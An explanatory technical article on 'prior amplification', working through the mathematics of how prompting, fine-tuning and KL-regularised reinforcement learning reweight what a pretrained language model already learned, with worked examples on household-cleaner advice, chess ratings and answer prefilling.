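# Prior amplification: steering a pretrained model by strengthening some of what it learned from internet data and weakening the rest

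## What prior amplification means

Prior amplification is an account of how developers make a language model trained on internet text useful. Such a model has learned from both good and bad writing, including sound and dangerous advice, and can produce any of these. On this account, the later stages of development mostly make the good behaviour more likely and the rest less likely, and teach the model little that is new. Ted Xiao's essay *Modern AI is Domestification* set out the idea under this name in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI research, on 27 May 2023.

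### Next-token prediction and base models

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program can draw one token according to those probabilities, add it to the text and run the model again, and in this way write whole passages. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

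P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Pretraining sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine these probabilities. At each position in an enormous corpus, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The training program adjusts the weights slightly to lower this loss. A model that has had only this training is called a base model.

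Continuing a document well takes a lot of knowledge. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that asks for 347 × 28 and begins a worked solution, which nobody can continue reliably without knowing the method for long multiplication. Continuing a forum thread takes some understanding of the people arguing in it, their aims and their ways of writing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They use the word *persona* for a character that a model has learned to simulate in this way, such as the careful pharmacist or the crank.

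Suppose someone asks a base model which household cleaners are safe to mix. Suppose also that when similar questions appear in the training corpus, 2% of the continuations are good answers that warn against combining bleach with ammonia. Another 90% are neither helpful nor harmful, such as another user asking the same thing or the thread turning into an argument about brands. In the remaining 8%, somebody recommends a mixture that gives off poisonous gas. These figures are invented, but they are good enough for checking the later arguments.

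Pretraining pushes the model towards exactly these proportions, because the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. If each kind of answer is treated as a single outcome, a model that gives the good answer 2% of the time, the indifferent one 90% and the harmful one 8% has an average loss of about 0.38, using natural logarithms. A model that gave them 90%, 9% and 1% of the time would have an average loss of about 2.54 on the same corpus, and more pretraining would move it back towards the corpus frequencies. A base model that recommends poisonous mixtures 8% of the time is therefore behaving as it was trained to.

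Xiao makes the same point in words, writing that the raw models "are not bad models" because they represent the data they came from. That data includes accomplished novels and brilliant software, but also toxic posts from the forum 4chan and buggy homework. It supplies the useful material as well as the variety and scale that make the model capable.

### Prompts and post-training

A prompt is the text that a model receives before it starts to write. It changes the output without changing the model, because the model's predictions depend on the preceding text. Developers can get a base model to act as a crude assistant by writing the prompt as a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant and letting the model write the assistant's next line. Marks and colleagues cite a 2021 example in which Amanda Askell and colleagues placed fourteen sample conversations before the user's question. These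 conversations made a helpful reply the most probable continuation, though the model was still only predicting text.

Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. It includes supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training raises the probability of those that score well. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually complete record of both phases for a model with 32 billion weights, built by a team led by the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining took about 47 days and covered about 5.5 trillion tokens, plus 100 billion in a midtraining stage, where developers lower the learning rate and add selected data, and another 100 billion of long documents. Post-training took about nine days, much of it spent trying out settings and testing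 the results. The team later ran reinforcement learning for another 21 days to make an improved version.

The same record shows that a base model's training data can differ a lot from the web. Ettinger and colleagues began with over nine trillion tokens of cleaned text, then chose how much of each kind to use, giving science and software far more weight than they have on the web. Within each topic they favoured quality; in one illustration, they discard the worst 40% of documents and repeat the best 5% seven times. Their midtraining data included instructions with answers (about 6% of the tokens) and worked-out reasoning (about 8%). A base model made like this has been trained on a good deal of assistant behaviour before post-training starts, and would probably score above 2% on the question about cleaners.

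### The definition and the five families of methods

Xiao defines prior amplification as the way "a set of desired priors can be projected and amplified" onto what a model has learned from internet-scale data. The essay considers image generators and robots as well as language models, and sorts the methods into five families.

Prompting is the easiest way to amplify a prior. Games between highly rated chess players contain better moves than games between beginners, so a prompt that presents a game as one between strong players should draw better moves from the model. This has limits. The model can easily follow a request to play like a chess computer, but that may not improve its moves. Asking it to play at a rating of 9000, far above what any human player has reached, corresponds to nothing in the data.

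Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, better set of examples, which developers either select from the original data or write from scratch. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Scores allow finer distinctions than a list of approved examples. In Xiao's illustration, a correct and confident answer scores 1.0, a correct but unsure one 0.5, and a wrong and confident one −2.0.

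In AI feedback, the same model or another one judges the answers, on the assumption that recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. With synthetic data, a model writes or labels the training examples. Xiao's example is Alpaca, a small model fine-tuned on answers from the much larger GPT-3. Xiao concedes in a footnote that Alpaca learned GPT-3's style and format better than its accuracy.

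The essay puts a one-line prompt and a week of training under one heading because of a hypothesis that was only days old when the essay appeared. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) had fine-tuned a model with 65 billion weights on just 1,000 examples, and human judges rated its answers equal to or better than those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43% of cases. They proposed that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats" to use with people. Xiao repeats the proposal nearly word for word, but replaces "formats" with "priors". This makes the claim much broader, since a prior could be honesty, malice or skill at chess, not just layout and tone. The experiment measured how much people liked the answers, so it supports the claim about formats better than the claim about priors.

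The more recent *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods by program length. It measures how long a computer program must be to reach a given score on a task when the program can use a model's weights without counting them towards its length. Prompts, fine-tuning datasets and altered weights all count. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, was enough for strong performance. But getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained typically took megabytes to gigabytes, and post-training cut that figure by several orders of magnitude. The paper deliberately sets no threshold at which a program stops selecting what the model knows and starts supplying knowledge, and such a threshold is hard to place.

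### Xiao's guide to choosing a method

The essay ends with a short decision guide for developers:

- If the original corpus contains all the capabilities and priors you want, try prompting; if not, fine-tune.
- If suitable fine-tuning data are easy to find, use supervised fine-tuning; if not, use human or AI feedback.
- With plenty of computing power, fine-tune the whole model; with little, train only a small set of added weights.
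- If existing models can generate good data, try synthetic data. If they can only check answers, use AI feedback or have the model review its own work. If they can do neither, stay with human feedback.

This advice was sensible in spring 2023 but is now dated. The guide treats the methods mostly as alternatives, whereas Ettinger and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, preference pairs and reinforcement learning one after another on the same model, whose midtraining data already included model-written text. Their reinforcement learning also relied heavily on rewards that a program can verify, such as whether code passes its tests, and the guide has no entry for these.

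A deeper problem is that the guide's opening line recommends fine-tuning when the corpus *lacks* what developers want, which leaves nothing to amplify. Either fine-tuning can add abilities, and "amplification" is the wrong word for some of what it does, or it cannot, and the advice will not work. The essay does not resolve this.

### What "prior" refers to

Xiao uses the word *prior* loosely. The essay refers to "dataset priors", the prior of visually pleasing images, human preference priors and AI priors. The word can mean either what the developer starts with or what the developer is aiming for. At least three meanings are worth distinguishing.

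The prior can mean the share of relevant text in the corpus that gives good advice about cleaners. It can also mean the model's own probability of giving good advice before any intervention. The invented example made these equal, but in practice they differ. The exact question may never occur in the corpus, so the model has to generalise from similar ones, and a slight change of wording can make the prompt look more like a safety leaflet or more like a joke thread. The learned probabilities can also cause errors on tasks where they should be irrelevant. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution in Large Language Models*, Zhang and McCoy (2025) studied tasks with a single right answer, such as counting or forming acronyms, and traced some failures to the model's learned preference for more familiar sequences of tokens. Telling the model not to rely on its prior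 knowledge greatly improved results.

The remaining meaning comes from statistics. In Bayes' rule, a prior is the probability of a hypothesis before some piece of evidence arrives, and the rule multiplies it by how well the hypothesis predicts that evidence:

P(hypothesis | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis)

Ordinary pretraining mainly supplies information, and affects a model's Bayesian priors, meaning its leanings towards some hypotheses over others, only as a by-product. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023) describes a separate procedure, "prior-training", that deliberately builds these leanings into a network so that it learns new tasks the way a Bayesian learner would. Bayes' rule does describe some ways of steering a model, but that has to be shown by argument, because it doesn't follow from the shared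 word "prior".

From here on, *prior* on its own means the model's probability of a behaviour before the intervention under discussion, so it changes during development. In the example, the prior of a good answer is 2% before supervised fine-tuning of the base model. If fine-tuning raises that to 40%, then 40% is the prior for the reinforcement learning that follows. Prior amplification means raising the probability of wanted behaviours that a model can already produce, relative to unwanted ones. The comparison with unwanted behaviours matters because an intervention that raised good answers from 2% to 4% and harmful ones from 8% to 16% would make the model answer more often but no better, with still four harmful answers for every good one.

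### Conditioning, further training and pretraining again

Developers can change the 2% in different ways. They can condition a fixed model with a prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged and has an effect only while the prompt is present. They can train the model further, which changes the weights and so affects every later conversation. Or they can pretrain again on different data.

Xiao counts further training as amplification, even though it rewrites the weights, because the definition depends on how behaviour changes, whatever the mechanism. If the model could already have written a good answer, and training makes that answer the usual one, then training has done what a very good and permanent prompt would do. Xiao more or less assumes this in the essay. For later evidence, Marks and colleagues point to a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, who found patterns of internal activity corresponding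 to traits such as sycophancy. Prompts and fine-tuning both shifted a model's behaviour through these patterns, which suggests that changes made in training "can be regarded as conditioning".

That is good evidence about character traits and weaker evidence about everything else. Marks and colleagues warn that post-training creates some internal representations from scratch, and that these may be harder to read with current methods, in which case researchers would mostly find the reused ones. Adjusting a model's weights does not limit it to what it had already learned. The running example is an easy case for amplification because the model already gives a good answer 2% of the time. A hundred attempts would include at least one good answer about 87% of the time, so training would usually have good answers to reinforce. Researchers disagree about whether post-training can also produce answers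 that a base model would almost never give.

Pretraining a model again gives post-training a new starting point. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) kept the undesirable text in the corpus but had a reward model score it, and trained the language model from the start to predict text given its score. Asking the model for high-scoring text cut undesirable output by up to a factor of ten, and its output satisfied the stated preferences much better than that of a model given ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with feedback. If the largest reduction they measured carried over to the question about cleaners, the harmful share would be near 0.8% instead of 8% before any post-training.

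## The mathematics of reweighting a model

In one common kind of training, developers reward a model for good answers and penalise it for moving away from the base model. An exact formula describes what amplification would do if this training achieved the best possible result. It multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by a factor that depends on the answer's reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

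### KL divergence

The penalty is a KL divergence, named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If two models give an answer y the probabilities q(y) and p(y), then

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) · log( q(y) / p(y) )

The sum runs over all possible answers, and the logarithm is natural. The sum measures how much more probable an answer is under q than under p, on a log scale, averaged over answers drawn from q. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if q can produce an answer that has zero probability under p.

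In the household cleaners example, the model that mostly gave good answers had an average loss of 2.54 on the corpus, compared with 0.38 for the model that matched the corpus. The difference, 2.16, is KL(corpus ‖ model). The 0.38 depends only on the corpus, so pretraining lowers this divergence whenever it lowers the loss. The reverse divergence, KL(model ‖ corpus), is 3.20. It differs because it averages over the model's answers instead of the corpus's.

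### Deriving the optimum

Let p₀(y|x) be the base model's probability of answer y to prompt x, and let R(x,y) be the reward for that answer. A positive number β sets the price of moving away from the base model. Training then looks for the distribution q that maximises

J(q) = Σ q(y|x) · R(x,y) − β · KL(q ‖ p₀)

Without the second term, the best q would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or split it among the answers tied for first. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

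The derivation below follows the one by Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, with signs changed to suit rewards. The probabilities must add up to one. The standard way to impose such a condition is to subtract a term containing an unknown number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

Σ q(y|x) · R(x,y) − β · Σ q(y|x) · log( q(y|x) / p₀(y|x) ) − λ · ( Σ q(y|x) − 1 )

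At the maximum, a tiny change to the probability of any one answer makes no difference to this expression. Its derivative with respect to each q(y|x) is therefore zero:

R(x,y) − β · [ log( q(y|x) / p₀(y|x) ) + 1 ] − λ = 0

Solving for the logarithm gives

log( q(y|x) / p₀(y|x) ) = R(x,y)/β − 1 − λ/β

The last two terms are the same for every answer. After exponentiating both sides they become a constant multiplier, whose value has to be whatever makes the probabilities add up to one. Writing that constant as 1/Z(x) gives the result:

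q*(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp( R(x,y)/β ) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ p₀(y|x) · exp( R(x,y)/β )

Exponential tilting reweights a model by multiplying the probability of each answer by a positive factor and then normalizing. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that the optimum is unique and that every answer with some probability under the base model keeps some. Tilting can therefore suppress a behaviour but not eliminate it. It also can't introduce a behaviour that has zero probability under the base model, because zero times any factor is still zero.

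Substituting q* back into the objective gives an identity that will be useful later:

J(q) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(q ‖ q*)

Z(x) does not depend on q, so maximising reward minus the penalty is the same as minimising the divergence from q to the tilted distribution.

### The example in numbers

If the good answers about cleaners get a reward of 1, the indifferent ones 0 and the harmful ones −1, and β is 0.25, then the rewards divided by β are 4, 0 and −4.

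| Kind of answer | Base model | Multiplier | Product | After tilting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2% | 54.6 | 1.092 | 54.8% |
| Indifferent | 90% | 1 | 0.900 | 45.1% |
| Harmful | 8% | 0.018 | 0.0015 | 0.07% |

The products add up to Z = 1.993, and dividing each product by Z gives the last column. Tilting the base model changes its ratio of good to harmful answers from 1:4 to roughly 750:1.

The best possible model still gives an indifferent answer 45% of the time because the penalty for giving only good answers would cancel almost all of the reward. A model that gave only good answers would receive the full reward of 1, but its divergence from the base model would be log(1/0.02), or 3.91. Multiplying by the penalty coefficient of 0.25 gives a penalty of 0.98, leaving a total of 0.02. The tilted model receives an average reward of only 0.55, but its penalty is 0.37, for a total of 0.17.

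Lowering β reduces the penalty for departing from the pretrained model. The share of good answers is 5.5% when β is 1, 14% when it is 0.5 and 99.8% when it is 0.1. At 0.1, the harmful share falls to about one answer in 120 million.

The table treats each kind of answer as one outcome, although it covers a huge number of texts. This is valid as long as all texts of one kind get the same reward, because the tilt then multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and leaves their relative frequencies unchanged. Suppose 19 in every 20 good answers are one-line warnings and the other explains the chemistry. If both get a reward of 1, the ratio stays at 19 to 1 for any β. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why such training can reduce variety.

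### When a rare behaviour overtakes a common one

To compare two answers a and b, divide the formula for one by the formula for the other. Z(x) cancels, and taking logarithms leaves

log( q*(a|x) / q*(b|x) ) = log( p₀(a|x) / p₀(b|x) ) + ( R(x,a) − R(x,b) ) / β

If answer a starts out rarer than answer b, the first term on the right is negative. Then a overtakes b only when the reward gap divided by β is greater than log( p₀(b|x) / p₀(a|x) ), the log ratio of their priors.

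Indifferent answers are 45 times as common as good ones in the base model. Good answers become more common than indifferent ones when the reward gap divided by β exceeds log 45, which is 3.81. With a reward gap of 1, this quotient is 4 at β = 0.25, so good answers are slightly more common, but at β = 0.27 it is only 3.70 and they are still less common. Li and Liu use this relation to explain why reward training can produce changes that look sudden. A behaviour can increase steadily relative to an alternative for a long time before it becomes the more common of the two.

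The example can also include a much rarer behaviour, such as correctly working out the concentration of gas in the reader's bathroom, with a prior of 10⁻¹² and a reward of 2, twice that of an ordinary good answer. The tilt multiplies its probability by e⁸, or about 2,981, and after rescaling the probability is 1.5 × 10⁻⁹. The model would give this answer about once in 670 million attempts, even though it is the best one available.

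To become as likely as ordinary good answers, it would need a reward about 5.9 higher than theirs, because log(2 × 10¹⁰) is 23.7 and a quarter of that is 5.9. Each further factor of ten in rarity adds about 0.58 to the required reward. The only alternative is to lower β, in this case to about 0.04, which also weakens the base model's influence on everything else.

### The Bayesian reading

The tilting formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with p₀ as the prior and exp(R/β) as the likelihood. Korbak and colleagues show that the correspondence can be made exact.

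For exp(R/β) to be a probability it cannot exceed one, so no reward can be above zero. This is easy to arrange, because subtracting the same amount from every reward changes only Z. With 1 subtracted, the three rewards become 0, −1 and −2. Imagine a reviewer who approves each answer with probability exp(R/β). This reviewer approves every good answer, 1.8% of the indifferent ones and 0.03% of the harmful ones, which comes to 3.65% of what the base model writes. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an approved answer is a good one:

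P(good | approved) = 1 × 0.02 / 0.0365 = 54.8%

All three values match those in the table. The optimum of the training objective is the distribution of the base model's answers given that the reviewer approved them.

The same distribution is therefore available without training. One could sample answers from the base model, show each one to the reviewer and keep the first that passes, which would take about 27 attempts on average. Korbak and colleagues treat filtering and fine-tuning as two ways of approximating one posterior. They separate choosing a target distribution from reaching it, because either can go wrong by itself. The rewards may be badly chosen, or the training may fail to produce the distribution they define.

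In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) applied this equivalence to models whose weights they could not change. Their program runs several attempts at a task, such as shopping on a website, in parallel. A small separate model estimates how much reward each unfinished attempt will earn, and the program drops weak attempts and copies promising ones. With enough computing power for each task, the method outperformed GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning that needs access to the weights.

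The Bayesian reading explains less about where the evidence comes from. Exponentiating a score is a convention, and Bayes' rule does not determine β, which sets how strongly a given score counts. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account gives little guidance on such settings. They also say it does not explain why other researchers had found that average reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model during training. The formula does predict a square-root relation for very weak tilts, but that does not explain why the relation should hold over a whole run.

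The posterior is also a distribution over the answers a model writes, so a model can become far more likely to give correct advice about bleach without learning anything about bleach.

### Projection and conditioning

Xiao's definition has desired priors "projected" onto a model, without giving the word a technical meaning. Information theory has one. The projection of a base model onto a set of constraints is the distribution that meets the constraints while staying closest to the base model in KL divergence:

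p = the c in C for which KL(c ‖ p₀) is smallest

Here C is the set of all distributions that satisfy the constraints. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) applies this to language models. Each of its constraints fixes the average value of some feature φ(y) of the text. For example, if a feature equals 1 when a text is about sports and 0 otherwise, an average of 1 requires every text to be about sports. An average of 0.5 for a feature that equals 1 when a text mentions a female character, and 0 otherwise, requires half of the texts to mention one.

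The solution is another exponential tilt. When no constraint rules out texts altogether, it has the form

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp( λ₁φ₁(y) + λ₂φ₂(y) + … )

The numbers λ replace R/β, but the developer no longer chooses them directly. The developer chooses a target share, such as half, and calculates how strong the tilt must be to reach it. With a fixed reward and a fixed β, the tilt is set in advance and determines the shares.

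Suppose the only constraint in the cleaners example is that half of the answers must be good. The tilt must then multiply the odds of a good answer by 49. The other answers share the remaining half of the probability in their old proportions, so 45.9% of all answers are indifferent and 4.1% are harmful. The harmful share has fallen only because the good share has grown. Projection keeps the original proportions wherever the constraints don't require a change, so a developer who wants fewer harmful answers relative to indifferent ones must add a constraint.

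A distribution with 50% good answers, 50% indifferent ones and no harmful ones would also satisfy the constraint, but it is slightly further from the base model: its divergence is 1.316, against 1.273 for the projection. The difference of 0.043 is exactly the divergence from this alternative to the projection. Khalifa and colleagues quote the general theorem, which resembles Pythagoras's theorem for right-angled triangles. For every c in C,

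KL(c ‖ p₀) = KL(c ‖ p) + KL(p ‖ p₀)

Divergences are never negative, so no other distribution in C can be as close to the base model as p is.

Conditioning on an event is the case where every answer must pass a test. Let b(y) be 1 if an answer passes and 0 if it fails. The projection is then the conditional distribution, p₀(y) · b(y) divided by the base model's total probability of passing. It gives failing answers zero probability and leaves the relative frequencies of the others unchanged. The reward formula approaches the same result if passing answers have reward 1, failing ones have reward 0 and β shrinks towards zero, but for any β above zero, some failing answers keep a nonzero probability.

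The divergence from the base model is then −log P(pass). Requiring an answer that is not harmful gives a divergence of 0.08, because 92% of the base model's answers pass, but 97.8% of the remaining answers are indifferent. The divergence is 3.91 for requiring a good answer and would be 27.6 for requiring the bathroom calculation.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) uses the word "conditioning" this broadly. A prompt conditions a model on some text having appeared, and the paper counts supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as other ways to extract a conditional distribution. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues were unsure, though, whether models trained on human feedback still behave like predictors. The algebra does not settle that question, because it describes only the probabilities of outputs, not how a network computes them.

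### Supervised fine-tuning and the other direction of KL

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining on different data. If p_demo is the distribution of the example answers, training minimises

−Σ p_demo(y|x) · log q(y|x) = KL(p_demo ‖ q) + a constant

This divergence has the example answers first and the model second, an order researchers call the forward direction, KL(target ‖ model). The identity for reinforcement learning, KL(q ‖ q*), uses the reverse direction, KL(model ‖ target).

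The direction of the KL divergence matters because real models fall short of their targets, and each direction penalises different shortfalls. If a model could represent any distribution and training ran to the end, both directions would lead to the same model, since both divergences are zero only when the model equals its target. Forward KL grows without limit as the model's probability for an answer in the examples approaches zero. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as pressure to keep some probability wherever the data have any. Reverse KL mainly penalises the model for writing things that the target makes unlikely, and puts little pressure on a model that never produces one of the target's good answers.

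Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also differ in where the training text comes from. In supervised fine-tuning, somebody else supplies the answers, so training can make an answer more likely even if the model would never have written it. In reinforcement learning, the model usually has to write an answer before training can reward it.

*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares forward and reverse KL by training a small model to match a teacher's probabilities, changing only the direction of the divergence. On news facts that the model did not know beforehand, forward KL brought accuracy to 38% and reverse KL to 11%. The gap was smaller on using software tools, where the model already scored 34% and so had more to amplify. There, forward KL reached 66% and reverse KL 56%. The comparison kept the settings from the main experiments, which used forward KL,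 and this may have put reverse KL at a disadvantage.

GX-Chen and colleagues show that in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the rewards, the base model and β determine how many peaks the target distribution has. The usual rule that forward KL makes a model cover every peak while reverse KL makes it fit only one is therefore a poor guide here.

The slogan also misleads about what a model forgets. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) simulated old knowledge and a new task as two bell curves. As the slogan suggests, forward KL preserved more of the old knowledge when the learner was a single bell curve. But when the learner had two bell curves, which is probably closer to a language model, reverse KL left the old knowledge largely intact and forward KL did not.

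Li and Liu show that supervised fine-tuning can also be written as a tilt. If the reward is set to β · log( p_demo(y|x) / p₀(y|x) ), the tilted distribution is exactly p_demo. So the fact that a training result fits the formula is weak evidence for prior amplification. A language model gives at least a minute probability to almost any string of tokens, which means nearly every result of training is a reweighting of the base model, even if the model has learned a new language. If the bathroom calculation made up 1% of the example answers, the multiplier would simply be ten billion. Li and Liu therefore consider it more useful to ask whether a behaviour was in the accessible support, meaning that the model could produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

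### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula describes the end point of training with unlimited samples. Suppose the bathroom calculation earned a reward of 10. The formula then predicts that it will make up more than 99.99% of answers, since e⁴⁰ is far larger than a trillion. But if the model samples a million answers, it has only about a one-in-a-million chance of producing the calculation even once, and reinforcement learning cannot reward an answer that never appears. For very rare behaviours, the formula can therefore predict a much larger increase than training will produce.

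The derivation also assumes that each answer's probability can change independently. In a network, the same weights produce all the answers to all the prompts, so an update that makes one answer more likely changes the probabilities of others too. To look for the effect of such limits, Khalifa and colleagues sampled a million texts from GPT-2, a small early model, and kept the 4,600 that contained the word "amazing". These were exact samples from the conditioned distribution. Yet when they fine-tuned GPT-2 on them, the version that best predicted held-out samples used the word in only 56% of its texts. Further training raised that figure, but by then the model was memorising its examples. The small number of examples may have been part of the problem.

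In the main experiments, the model was trained directly towards the projection. About 7% of the biographies written by a version of GPT-2 were about women, and training with a target of 50% raised this to about 36%. For scientists, the target was 40%, and training raised their share from 1.5% to about 20%.

Different prompts also share weights, so training on one can change the answers to others. The formula applies to each prompt separately, so in theory training on arithmetic should leave answers about safety unchanged. Chen and colleagues trained models of up to eight billion weights on one task at a time and tested them on others, including refusing harmful requests. Supervised fine-tuning caused substantial losses on the other tasks, while reinforcement learning caused few. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference in most cases. The researchers attribute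 reinforcement learning's advantage to the model learning from its own current answers.

Optimisation also introduces errors, because training programs estimate the direction of improvement from samples, often generated by a slightly older version of the model. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) work out how to weight such samples so that each update follows the intended KL objective. Without the right weights, a program can optimise a different objective from the one its designers specified.

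Developers do not always include a penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) left it out and rewarded only success, so any model that always succeeded would have been optimal. Reinforcement learning still moved the model much less than supervised fine-tuning did for the same gain in accuracy. They proved that, in a simplified setting, reinforcement learning reaches the successful solution nearest to the starting model in KL divergence, which is the idea behind projection. They also built a small image-sorting task in which they could calculate the nearest correct set of labels. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels preserved more of the network's earlier skills than reinforcement learning did.

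## Prompts and opening words

A prompt can change a fixed model's answers a great deal, because the text so far is evidence about what kind of document it belongs to. Suppose that 1% of the texts containing the question about cleaners are safety pages, where 90% of the answers are good, and the other 99% are forum threads, where only 1.1% are. Together they give the familiar 2%. Now put the heading "Household safety: your questions answered" above the question, and suppose this heading is 200 times as likely on a safety page as in a thread. Bayes' rule moves the odds of a safety page from 1:99 to 200:99, a probability of about 67%. The probability of a good answer becomes

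0.67 × 0.90 + 0.33 × 0.011 ≈ 0.61

A false heading in a prompt can still steer a model. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a prompt conditions a model only on an observation, such as a page with "New York Times" at the top, not on the newspaper having actually published it. A prompt helps when similar text in the training data usually appears with the kind of text the developer wants.

### Chess ratings

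Xiao's chess example in The Gradient relies on the same mechanism. Game records often include the players' Elo ratings, so a model can learn that higher ratings go with better moves.

Not every model learns to match its play to the rating in its prompt. In *ChessGPT* (2023), Feng and colleagues prompted a language model with different player ratings and scored its moves by how often such moves won in real games. The scores barely changed with the rating. The researchers suspected that the model had learned one average way of playing for all ratings.

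Other researchers have had more success by training the connection between text and play directly. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) attached a text encoder to a fixed chess network and trained the attachment on descriptions filled in from game records. The model's play varies continuously with the rating in the prompt. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) used descriptions of playing style written by language models. These covered 30 million sides, counting each player's side of a game separately. When prompted to castle queenside, the model did so in 94% of its games, up from 13%.

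Prompting a chess model for strength is harder than prompting it for style. Badanin warns that a model told to attack at all costs may give up pieces without a plan and lose. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a model called Allie on 91 million online games, each preceded by both players' ratings. They tested several versions in 7,483 games against people. The versions that relied on the rating alone matched their opponents' strength much less closely than a version that also searched ahead, including against opponents rated 2500. Strong players find many of their moves by calculation, and a rating in the prompt probably can't replace that.

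A rating of 9000 fails for a different reason. Allie represents a rating k as a blend of two learned vectors, one for weak play (500) and one for strong play (3000):

e_k = γ · e_weak + (1 − γ) · e_strong, where γ = (3000 − k) / 2500

A user can put 9000 into the formula, which makes γ −2.4 and the result 3.4 times the strong vector minus 2.4 times the weak one. But no game in the training data began with anything like this vector, so training never determined which moves should follow it.

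An absurd label in a prompt can worsen the answers of a model trained on general text. In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, from March 2023, Cleo Nardo considers a prompt describing a character with an IQ of 9000. Truthful writers don't describe people like that, so the description is evidence that the text is fiction, and supposed geniuses in bad fiction make stupid mistakes to serve the plot. Nardo therefore expects worse answers than from a character who is merely smart and honest. Adding that the story is completely true won't help much, since storytellers write that too. This is an argument rather than a measured result, but it explains why more praise in a prompt doesn't necessarily produce better answers.

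Developers can also select the data before training. According to an OpenAI paper quoted by Willison (2024), GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games only from players rated 1800 or higher. Such a model needs less steering from the prompt, because its training data contains few beginners' games in that format.

### Two tokens that rival reinforcement learning

Developers can also supply the first words of the answer and let the model write the rest, which is known as prefilling. It only adds text, unlike activation steering, which changes the network's internal activity. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, used prefilling to study how much depends on an answer's opening. They split the probability of an answer to a problem x into an opening c and a continuation y:

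p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) · p(y | x, c)

Prefilling fixes c and doesn't change the second factor, so it shows how well the base model already continues from an opening it might rarely choose.

Wang and colleagues looked for good openings without using any correct answers. A search program listed 20 openings of one or two tokens that were likely on average across 100 mathematics problems. The model then answered each of 30 problems 16 times with each opening. For each problem, they calculated the entropy of the 16 final answers, which is zero when all the answers agree and rises as they vary more. They chose the opening with the lowest average entropy. Sixteen answers can agree and still be wrong, but the method worked well for Olmo-3-7B, a smaller relative of the Olmo model described earlier. When they later scored 500 openings against the correct answers, the chosen opening scored within 1.1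 percentage points of the best.

That choice was a full stop and a blank line (together one token), followed by "Okay". For Qwen3-14B, a base model from Alibaba, it was "Alright" followed by a comma. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that were correct. MATH-500 and GSM8K are sets of mathematics problems, AIME is a harder mathematics competition, and HumanEval tests programming.

| Model and test | No fixed opening | Fixed opening | After reinforcement learning |
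|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 42 | 78 | 75 |
| Olmo-3-7B, GSM8K | 45 | 86 | 61 |
| Olmo-3-7B, AIME 2024 | 12 | 23 | 35 |
| Olmo-3-7B, HumanEval | 50 | 70 | 69 |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 72 | 87 | 87 |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 10 | 30 | 27 |
| Qwen3-14B, HumanEval | 86 | 83 | 89 |

On MATH-500, two opening tokens improved results as much as reinforcement learning did. On AIME, Olmo did much better with reinforcement learning than with the opening tokens alone, so the tokens do not account for all of the gains from training.

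Olmo's low starting score is partly due to how it began its responses. More than half of its unaided responses opened with a full stop and a single line break, often followed by the word "Answer" and a guess, and only a quarter of these responses were correct. Given 16 attempts at each MATH-500 problem, the unaided model solved 94% of them at least once, and the fixed opening raised this only to 95%. The opening therefore made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Qwen's results on AIME are less clear, because the share of problems solved within 16 attempts rose from 38% to 62%.

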